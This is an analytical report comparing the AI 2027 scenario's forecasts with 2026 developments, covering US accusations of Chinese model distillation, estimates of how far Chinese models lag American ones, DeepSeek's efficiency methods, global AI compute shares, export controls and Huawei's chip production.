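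On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies had done so in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

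| Company | Period given by the agencies | What they say it took |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Reasoning and specialist skills, for its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Programming and customer-service skills, for its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Reasoning and programming skills, for its M2 model |
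| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Programming and the ability to carry out tasks, for its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data, among others |

The agencies said the companies hid their requests by spreading them over many accounts, cloud services and resellers. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions to save money, and automatic systems switched routes when an American company blocked one. Some campaigns tried to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning as well as their answers. The agencies advised American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training.

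They also wrote that the companies likely acted "with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker accusation than state direction. CyberScoop, in *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, took it to mean that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, Chinese intelligence plans and carries out the theft.

### How much distillation explains

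The Chinese government rejected the accusations. A Chinese Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said in July that Washington had no actual evidence and was applying a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). After the advisory, the Chinese embassy called the charge a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* (2026).

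The ministry also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain their quality. MiniMax's switch within a day weakens this argument, because it shows how quickly a company can start collecting answers from a new model. But the company still needs time to train on those answers, so distilling a new American model can contribute little to a Chinese model that was nearly finished when the American one came out.

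The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development, but that is hard to establish from the volume of traffic. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion cannot replace the basic training. They can matter much more in the later stages, when a developer teaches a base model to reason, write programs and use tools. Most of the skills on the agencies' list are taught at this stage. But the counts don't measure how much the collected data improved the companies' models.

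The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1, so they could only have contributed to later updates.

Kimi K3 is the best public evidence that Chinese developers do more than copy. *What the New Kimi K3 Model Really Means*, by Coutures, Drew and Holmes, reported that it beat GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 on a major programming leaderboard run by the company Arena. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said this challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. One leaderboard is not conclusive, because a developer can train a model specifically for the skills it measures. Kratsios himself had written in April that distilled models do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale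 espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

The American companies also have an interest in the dispute, because they compete with the Chinese firms they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls. Their evidence of large-scale distillation is still strong, because several companies reported it separately and Anthropic traced some accounts to individual researchers. Distillation probably made the Chinese models cheaper and somewhat better, but nobody has shown how far behind they would be without it.

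### Distillation in place of theft

As of late 2026, distillation has had some of the effects that theft has in the scenarios. It has helped Chinese developers benefit from expensive American research, and it has become a source of conflict between the US and Chinese governments. The US response has been milder than in *AI 2027*, where the president orders cyberattacks. After the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, CNN reported.

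A Chinese company can also get some of the benefit of a powerful American model by using it to speed up research, without copying anything. According to the advisory, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development.

Distillation works only on a model that outsiders can use. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research, so DeepCent could not have distilled it. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for four months before releasing it, and a rival needs two more months to collect answers and train on them. A rival that relies on distillation alone will stay at least six months behind. At the 25-fold research speed-up that OpenBrain reaches in August 2027, those six months would equal more than 12 years of ordinary algorithmic research.

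American companies can also make distillation harder at any time by blocking accounts or weakening their models' answers, but they cannot take back stolen weights. The longer they keep their best models unreleased, the less China can gain from distillation and the more from stealing weights or secrets.

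## How far Chinese models lag behind American ones

In *AI 2027*, the Chinese company DeepCent trails the American company OpenBrain by about six months in mid-2026, two months in August 2027 and three months by that November. The AI Futures Project later defended these numbers, describing a lag of three to six months through 2028. Only the six-month figure is for a date that has already arrived.

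In August 2027, OpenBrain does research at 25 times the ordinary pace, so it makes about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months. DeepCent works at ten times the ordinary pace and would need five months to make the same progress.

### Measuring the lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take the best Chinese model and find the last time the best American model was no better than it. But companies release models at irregular intervals, and two models rarely have the same score. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to handle this. Comparing the Chinese model with the next weaker American one overstates the lag, and comparing it with the next stronger one understates it. scaling01 prefers the third way, which is to fit smooth trend lines to the scores and compare those.

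Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 points on it, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 151.6. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024.

| Calculation | Lag |
|---|---|
| From GPT-5's release (7 August 2025) to Kimi K2.6's (20 April 2026) | 8.4 months |
| The same, minus 1.4 months of progress because Kimi K2.6 is 1.6 points better | 7 months |
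| From the release of Google's stronger Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) to Kimi K2.6's | 5 months |

The scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6's margin of error runs from 148 to 159 points, a range that includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight months apart.

The choice of tests can matter even more. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On its own tests, CAISI (2026) found the model similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and some were not public, so developers could not easily train for those.

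| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (natural sciences) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench, not public (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
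| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

To combine such results, CAISI assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers. It then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

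DeepSeek hardly lagged in cost at equal ability. The closest American match in ability and price was GPT-5.4 mini, which had come out in March. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. In 2025, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on both cost and performance.

*AI 2027* compares the best models that American and Chinese companies have internally, which outsiders cannot test. If an American company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it and a Chinese company does so for one month, a public lag of six months means an internal lag of nine. Epoch AI warns that its estimates of the lag may be too low for this reason. Another reason it gives is that open-weight models, which anyone can download, tend to do worse on private tests. Nearly all the leading Chinese models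 are open-weight.

### DeepSeek's methods

DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 and its R1 model of January 2025 were the first to make many Americans doubt that China was far behind. V3 saves computing power in several ways:

- It has 671 billion parameters (another word for weights) but uses only about 37 billion for each token. The model contains many small networks, called experts, and picks a few of them each time. This takes about an eighteenth of the calculation that a conventional model of the same size would need.
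- To write the next token, a language model consults stored data about all the earlier ones. DeepSeek compresses this data, so each chip can serve more users.
- Most of the arithmetic in training uses 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This is faster but less precise, so DeepSeek keeps more digits where rounding errors would do harm.
- DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with export controls. Its engineers scheduled the work so that the chips could exchange data and calculate at the same time.

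DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further in reasoning. The model writes several answers to a mathematics or programming problem, and a program checks which are right. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the best in the group. DeepSeek compares the answers only with one another, so it does not need the second large model that a common alternative uses to judge them. R1 learned through this training to reason at length and correct its own mistakes.

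Other Chinese companies have found ways to save memory and computing power. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes techniques that can halve the chip memory Alibaba's Qwen models need, and Moonshot's method for storing a model's weights as 4-bit numbers.

### What the $6 million covered

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives a training time of about 2.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, the source of the famous "$6 million" figure. This covers only the training of V3, not the earlier research and experiments, salaries, or the later work on R1.

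The AI Futures Project cites a later analysis that put DeepSeek's real cost at about $1.6 billion. A figure that large only makes sense if it includes all the company's chips, which DeepSeek could also use for experiments, other models and customers. It is compatible with a cost of about $6 million for training V3, because the smaller figure is what someone who already knew exactly how to build the model could have spent on rented computing, and becoming able to build it cost far more.

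V3 was still unusually efficient. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about an eighth of the computing that Anthropic used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 scored three points higher on Epoch AI's index. However, the estimate for Claude is speculative, and V3 came out six months later, so it benefited from more progress across the field.

The AI Futures Project called DeepSeek's R1 very impressive but saw no Chinese lead in algorithms. It argued that Western models of the same period probably offered better performance for their price. It added that DeepSeek had bought many chips just before export controls took effect, a purchase that would be harder to repeat. DeepSeek also published its main methods, so American companies could use them on many more chips.

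### Whether talent can replace compute

Some readers of *AI 2027* objected that China's researchers could make up for its shortage of chips. China has four times America's population and produces twice as many doctorates in science and engineering. The AI Futures Project replied that the United States attracts talent from around the world, and that good ideas leak between companies too quickly for either country to get far ahead. It also argued that extra researchers help little without more compute.

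This last point was based on its model of automated research, in which a talent pool 1,000 times larger, with every AI worker as good as the best human researchers, makes algorithmic progress only 25 times faster. It described a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times as one that, on that scale, "barely even registers".

That conclusion is too strong. If research speed grows as a fixed power of the talent pool, the power must be about 0.47, because 1,000^0.47 is about 25. Two to four times as much talent would then make research 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. The AI Futures Project gives the leading American company 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as its Chinese rival, and the faster research could offset much of that advantage.

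The project's other evidence suggests that talent has a smaller effect. OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. If this split reflects how much each contributes to progress, the exponent on talent is about one-seventh, and two to four times as much talent would speed up research by only 10 to 22 percent. But much of a company's compute serves customers, so its budget is a poor guide to how much each contributes to research.

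A larger population also doesn't automatically produce more top AI researchers, and the AI Futures Project assumed the two- to fourfold advantage only for the sake of argument. Talent could probably shorten China's lag somewhat, but only a very large advantage could make up for a severe shortage of chips.

In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also said that limited computing power, not talent, was the main reason China was 6 to 18 months behind, according to Li (2026) in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*. Chan wrote in testimony to a House committee that Chinese AI companies, especially startups, lack chips partly because they have less money to buy them.

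### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek designed V4 to run well on Huawei's Ascend chips. But US officials say the company trained it on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.AI's GLM-5.1 did about as well as V4 on most public tests, according to the same article, so by then China's frontier AI no longer depended on one exceptional company.

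Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 came first in Arena's programming ranking and placed ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking, while costing 40 percent less than Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's flagship until Claude Fable 5 replaced it in June.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up. The lag was only a few weeks if counted from the arrival of the next stronger American model, but this method understates it.

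Skeptics gave longer estimates. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged the model to be at least four months behind overall, and probably six. He thought Moonshot was closer in the later stages of training than in the initial stage. He also wrote that the lag had shrunk in months, but that each month now brought more progress. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* noted that Moonshot itself did not place the model at the frontier.

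The largest measured gap was in hacking. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked Kimi K3 to develop attacks exploiting 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser. The model never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 got through an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes did not estimate how many months behind these results put Kimi K3, and they did not test its other skills.

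### Whether the gap has narrowed

The security company Recorded Future (2025) put the Chinese lag at 3–6 months on public rankings. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that UK AISI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models on hacking tasks fell from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. In October 2026, DeepSeek researchers estimated internally that they were about 3–6 months behind, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

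| Period or date | Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Early 2025 | UK AISI | Open-weight models and the frontier, hacking | 6–10 |
| 2025 | Recorded Future | Chinese and American models on public rankings | 3–6 |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
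| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | 8 |
| Mid-2026 | UK AISI | Open-weight models and the frontier, hacking | 4–7 |
| July 2026 | Liang | Chinese and American AI | 6–18 |
| July 2026 | thezvi | Kimi K3 and the frontier | At least 4, probably 6 |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek researchers | DeepSeek and the frontier | 3–6 |

Epoch AI calculated its seven-month and four-month figures differently, so they do not show that the lag fell. For 2026 it counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the American model was better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model has to score higher than the American one, the lag is six months. The average gap in that period was 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. By Epoch AI's comparison, the lag of open-weight models had grown slightly, from an average of three months before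 October 2025.

Percentages are even harder to interpret, because a gap of a few percent can mean almost nothing on an easy test but many months of work on a hard one. Estimates also differ. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that the Chinese performance gap fell from 15 percent early in 2026 to 9 percent in May, and to about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. But Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) had already reported a gap of 2.7 percent in April, from Stanford's AI Index.

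Chinese models stayed roughly half a year behind American ones through the spring of 2026, and Kimi K3 probably narrowed the gap somewhat in July. The gap in hacking ability has shrunk more clearly, by two or three months since early 2025. There is no comparable measurement in months for the American models released since then.

The Chinese companies ran into delays in the autumn. Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI released the smaller GLM-5.4 instead. Moonshot expected the gap between its major models to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing abroad. These delays may widen the lag in 2027, but they are too recent to show up in the measurements.

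### Efficiency and the assumed lag

Chinese developers' use of efficiency to catch up supports the assumption in *AI 2027* more than it contradicts it. The scenario's predicted lag of about six months in mid-2026 was close to what outside testers found, though this was not a very demanding prediction because it mostly continued the pattern of 2025. The later lags of two and three months depend instead on a theft that has not happened and on research speed-ups far above those assumed for 2026.

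Efficient training also does not explain how a Chinese company would match a model it has never seen. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the abilities Chinese developers build with their own chips, data and talent from those they get from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation. DeepSeek's researchers thought their lag could grow to nine months if they lost distillation altogether.

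According to tilmanr and Schaeffer, a decision about slowing down should depend mainly on how the gap would change if the Americans slowed. Suppose a Chinese company is six months behind but, without American help, would advance at only half the American pace. If the American leader stopped completely, the Chinese company would need a year to catch up. The lag measured today could therefore make a pause look riskier than it is. It could also understate the American lead in a scenario like *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself.

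## Shares of the world's AI computing power

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain pulls ahead again after the theft because it has twice as much compute as DeepCent. That ratio depends on how much of the world's compute China has, how much of China's compute one project can use, and how much compute the leading American company has.

### The compute forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to the scenario, counts only chips at least about a quarter as efficient as Nvidia's H100. The test uses total processing performance, which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. A chip must score at least 4,000 overall and at least 4 per square millimeter. The H100 scores about 15,800 overall and 19.4 per square millimeter. The threshold lies just below the A100, Nvidia's best chip of 2021.

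Dean then converts all these chips into H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip with two and a half times the H100's processing performance counts as 2.5.

| Year | Made that year (million H100e) | World stock at year's end (million H100e) | Spending on AI data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 4 | $110 billion |
| 2024 | 5 | 8.5 | $270 billion |
| 2025 | 11 | 18 | $400 billion |
| 2026 | 25 | 40 | $600 billion |
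| 2027 | 60 | 100 | $1 trillion |

The world's stock of AI computing power grows about 2.25 times a year because chips of a given size become 1.35 times as powerful each year and factories produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Silicon itself is not scarce in this forecast, since AI chips used at most 3 percent of the chipmaker TSMC's most advanced production capacity in 2023. The bottlenecks are at later stages of production, in packaging the chips and in making high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Dean expects capacity for both to double every year, but divides that growth by 1.2 because each generation is harder to make.

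OpenAI was renting about 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, or 5 percent of the world's stock. Dean uses it as the example of a leading company and expects its share to reach 20 percent by December 2027. Since the world's stock would also grow about tenfold, the company would have about 40 times as much compute. He reasons that revenue from AI lets the leading developers buy more chips than other users can. He warns that his "leading company" could stand for any of the top three.

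This part of the forecast extends trends in manufacturing and spending, so it can be accurate even if AI improves more slowly than in the scenario.

### The stock of chips in 2025 and 2026

The research group Epoch AI estimates the world's stock from chip sales. Its unit is nearly the same as Dean's, but it compares chips by how many 8-bit operations they can do (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, slightly more than Dean's 18 million. Only about 16 million of the 20 million were running if data centers take three months to install new chips, and about 12 million if they take six.

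The stock tripled during 2025, so it must have been just under 7 million at the start of the year, not the 8.5 million Dean had assumed. His figure for the end of 2025 was still about right because he also underestimated the growth during the year.

The world's stock of AI computing power in 2026 is ahead of Dean's forecast. Epoch AI reports that the amount of new compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that holds throughout 2026, the 13 million H100e added in 2025 would be followed by about 33 million, for a total of 53 million instead of Dean's 40 million. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone should ship about 23 million this year, nearly as much as Dean expected from all manufacturers combined. Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100e of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The stock would only need to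 double in 2027 to pass 100 million.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, also found compute growth in 2025 "mostly on pace" in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), though the scenario's measurable predictions overall were coming true at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. The largest training run may have been an exception. The AI Futures Project thought, though it was very unsure, that no company had yet trained a model with substantially more compute than OpenAI's GPT-4.5 of February 2025. In the scenario, OpenBrain had already trained Agent-1 with four times as much compute as its predecessor. The companies got their chips but seem to have used them for other things. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

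### The leading American companies

In the same work, Epoch AI estimates how much compute five American developers used in December 2025. The third column below shows each estimate as a share of the 16 million H100e that were probably running.

| Developer | Used in December 2025 (million H100e) | Share of running chips | Dean's share for late 2024 | Dean's forecast for late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
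| OpenAI | 1.74 | 11% | 5% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 10% | 6% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 7% | 4% | 11% |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 | 4% | 2% | 12% |

The figure for Google DeepMind could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million, so it may have had more than OpenAI.

OpenAI is close to the forecast path. Dean projected that the leading company would have 9 percent of the world's compute from mid-2025 to early 2026. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, so its share grew by a third. At those rates it would have about 15 percent at the end of 2026 and 19 percent a year later.

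The forecast's assumption that one American company is the clear leader looks weaker. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In 2026, Anthropic also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center. The AI Futures Project estimated that the top American companies were zero to two months apart at the end of 2025, whereas OpenBrain's competitors in the scenario trail by three to nine months. If two or three companies keep growing together, each could have well under 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, even though American developers together have more than Dean expected.

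### What China's share counts

Estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 percent, largely because they measure different things. A company in one country can own a chip that is located in a second and used by a customer in a third, possibly for work unrelated to AGI.

The computing power a company owns can differ greatly from the amount its AI lab uses. At the end of 2025, Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its AI lab used less than a third of that, because Google rents chips to other companies and uses many for services such as video recommendations. OpenAI used slightly more than Google's lab but owned almost none, because it rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

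| Measure | Estimate for China | What the estimate includes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 9% in late 2024, 8% in late 2027 (Dean) | Only ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu |
| Chips owned | Just over 5% in late 2025 (Epoch AI) | All Chinese companies, but no smuggled chips |
| Chips in the country | 15% in 2024 (AI Futures Project) | Smuggled and Chinese-made chips too |
| Chips used | 14% in late 2024, 13% in late 2027 (Dean) | Chips rented abroad too |
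| Chips used for AGI work | 2–3% in late 2024, 12% in late 2027 (Dean) | Only the part that goes to AGI development |

Dean reached 14 percent by starting with the 9 percent that the four big companies owned and adding half of the chips in the "rest of the world". Many of those are in Malaysia and Singapore, where he thought Chinese companies probably rented them or smuggled them into China. He then assumed that China would devote 90 percent of its compute to AGI by the end of 2027, up from 20 percent in late 2024. (He also gives the 2024 figure as 40 percent, which does not fit his other numbers.) China's AGI effort therefore grows greatly in the forecast, even though China's share of the world's compute falls slightly.

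The story's 12 percent figure for China is for mid-2026 and covers smuggled chips, older imports and Chinese-made chips. The 15 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project's later reply to critics, which gave the United States 75 percent and everyone else 10 percent. The reply cited *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 machines, in support. The survey sorts machines by location but cautions that location does not show who uses them, because customers can rent many of them remotely.

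China's share also depends on the unit. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, China had about 5 percent of the world's AI compute measured in H100e but 11.5 percent measured by electricity use. Both figures cover roughly the same chips. They differ because the Chinese chips need about two and a half times as much power for the same processing performance.

*AI 2027* gives China 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, which would be 2.4 million of 20 million H100e. A 5 percent share is 1 million, so Chinese companies would need another 1.4 million from smuggling and foreign data centers. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought in over 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, and reports of at least tens of thousands more in 2025. Together these might add 1 percentage point to China's share. Dean's assumption about foreign chips would add another 4 or 5 points,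 bringing the total to about 10 or 11 percent, but nearly half of that total rests on a guess about who was renting chips in Southeast Asia. The share of the world's compute that China owned was clearly smaller than Dean thought, and it had been falling.

### Why pooling matters more than the total

The United States has five times as much compute as China, with 75 percent of the world's chips to China's 15 percent. Yet the AI Futures Project expected the leading Chinese developer to be only three to six months behind. It reasoned that a developer can train and experiment only with the chips it controls, and that American chips are spread over many competing companies.

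If China puts two-thirds of its 15 percent of the world's AI compute into one project, that project has 10 percent. A leading American developer with 15 to 20 percent then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much. In general, the American advantage is the leading developer's share divided by the Chinese project's share, which is China's total share multiplied by the fraction it pools.

| Assumption | Chinese project | American leader | American advantage |
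|---|---|---|---|
| China pools two-thirds of 15% | 10% | 15–20% | 1.5–2 times |
| China pools two-thirds of 12% | 8% | 15–20% | 1.9–2.5 times |
| No pooling; an average one of China's four big companies | 2.25% | 15–20% | 7–9 times |
| No pooling; DeepSeek | 1% | 15–20% | 15–20 times |
| Both countries pool two-thirds | 10% | 50% | 5 times |
| China pools two-thirds of the 5% it owned in late 2025; OpenAI leads | 3.3% | 11% | 3.3 times |

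Reducing China's share from 15 to 12 percent changes the result by a quarter. If China does not pool its chips, the American advantage is more than four times as large. The close race in *AI 2027* therefore depends heavily on a Chinese state project, whose prospects depend on politics. If the United States pools its chips too, the fivefold advantage returns. This is roughly what happens in the slowdown ending, where the president raises OpenBrain's share to 50 percent.

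In the story, China pools its compute gradually. In mid-2026, DeepCent's group uses almost half of China's compute, or about 6 percent of the world's total. OpenBrain has about 14 percent, 2.3 times as much, while it trains Agent-2. The share of Chinese compute inside the development zone rises from 40 percent in February 2027 to 70 percent at the end of the year.

The AI Futures Project assumed poor enforcement of export controls, fast and nearly complete Chinese pooling, and hardly any American pooling, and it considered these assumptions generous to China. The calculation also favors China by treating a pool of mixed chips as equal to the same number of H100e in one modern data center. Old Nvidia chips, smuggled chips and Huawei chips need different software and are often far apart, so they are hard to combine for one large training run. They are more useful for running many separate copies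 of a finished model, which is much of what an automated research project does.

### Export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that the controls made compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, which were also spending only a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies. On those estimates, American companies would be buying 6.4 times as much new compute if they paid normal prices. The project concluded that the gap would stay about the same, but if purchases continued at that ratio, it would slowly widen beyond five to one.

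The rules then changed several times. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier limits. Official exports paused, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new Chinese compute, according to Epoch AI. The US government allowed H20 sales again that summer. In December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Nvidia was preparing those exports in April 2026.

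Large sales of H200s to China could raise its share of the world's AI computing power more than its own factories can in the next two years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies owned about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Huawei should add about 0.9 million in 2026. Together, that is about 4 percent of a world stock of 53 million, and 3 million H200s would raise it to 9 percent. If China pooled two-thirds of its chips and the leading American company had 15 percent of the world's, those H200s would reduce the American advantage from about 6 times to 2.4 times. These estimates leave out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips made by smaller Chinese manufacturers.

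The scenario's team treated weak enforcement as the pessimistic case for the United States and did not consider that Washington might deliberately allow better chips into China.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling matters more to individual companies than to the national total. One hundred thousand H100s are only half a percent of the world's stock, but they would have more than doubled DeepSeek's supply in late 2024. The AI Futures Project estimates that DeepSeek then had about 85,000 H100e, barely 1 percent of the world's compute.

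The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls, had a budget of about $200 million in 2025. The AI Futures Project cited a proposal by the think tank CNAS to add $57 million: $12 million for a registry of AI chips with random inspections, and $45 million to modernize the agency. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. Either proposal would make it harder to resell chips secretly.

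Tracking the location of chips does little to prevent Chinese companies from renting them, since a Chinese company can use chips in a Malaysian data center while they stay where the exporter said they would. Epoch AI's ownership figures count these chips toward the company that owns the data center, so China's measured share would not change even if its developers moved much of their work abroad. Moonshot is expected to face delays without foreign compute, which suggests that at least one leading Chinese developer depends on it.

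### Huawei and the memory shortage

Some readers objected that the forecast ignored Chinese chipmaking. Dean modeled production through TSMC and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, and did not estimate Chinese factories' output separately. A week after *AI 2027* appeared, Huawei announced CloudMatrix 384, a system that connects 384 of its Ascend chips to make up for the weaker performance of each one.

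The AI Futures Project replied that the forecast did cover Chinese production, in the part that divides the world's compute among countries. Dean expected China to make large numbers of chips that were about three years behind Nvidia's. The AI Futures Project added that Huawei's system needed about twice as much silicon and memory as Nvidia's for the same performance. Huawei got the silicon from TSMC and the memory from Samsung, and could not count on either supplier if export controls tightened.

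The readers were right that the forecast included too little about how many chips China could make, but a fuller analysis would have lowered China's share, at least in H100e. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025. The 2026 chips would total 880,000 H100e, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, because Nvidia makes about four times as many chips and they are on average nearly seven times as powerful.

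High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on Huawei's production. Before the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks from abroad, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of the memory sources for this year's chips shows that China makes little HBM itself.

| Ascend chips made in 2026 | Source of memory |
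|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory of another type, probably Chinese |
| 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 | Newly smuggled HBM |

China also has trouble making processors. SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei's best chip of 2026 has about half the processing performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

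Huawei's software also makes its chips harder to use, which the H100e figures don't measure. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. For the same reason, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they could get them.

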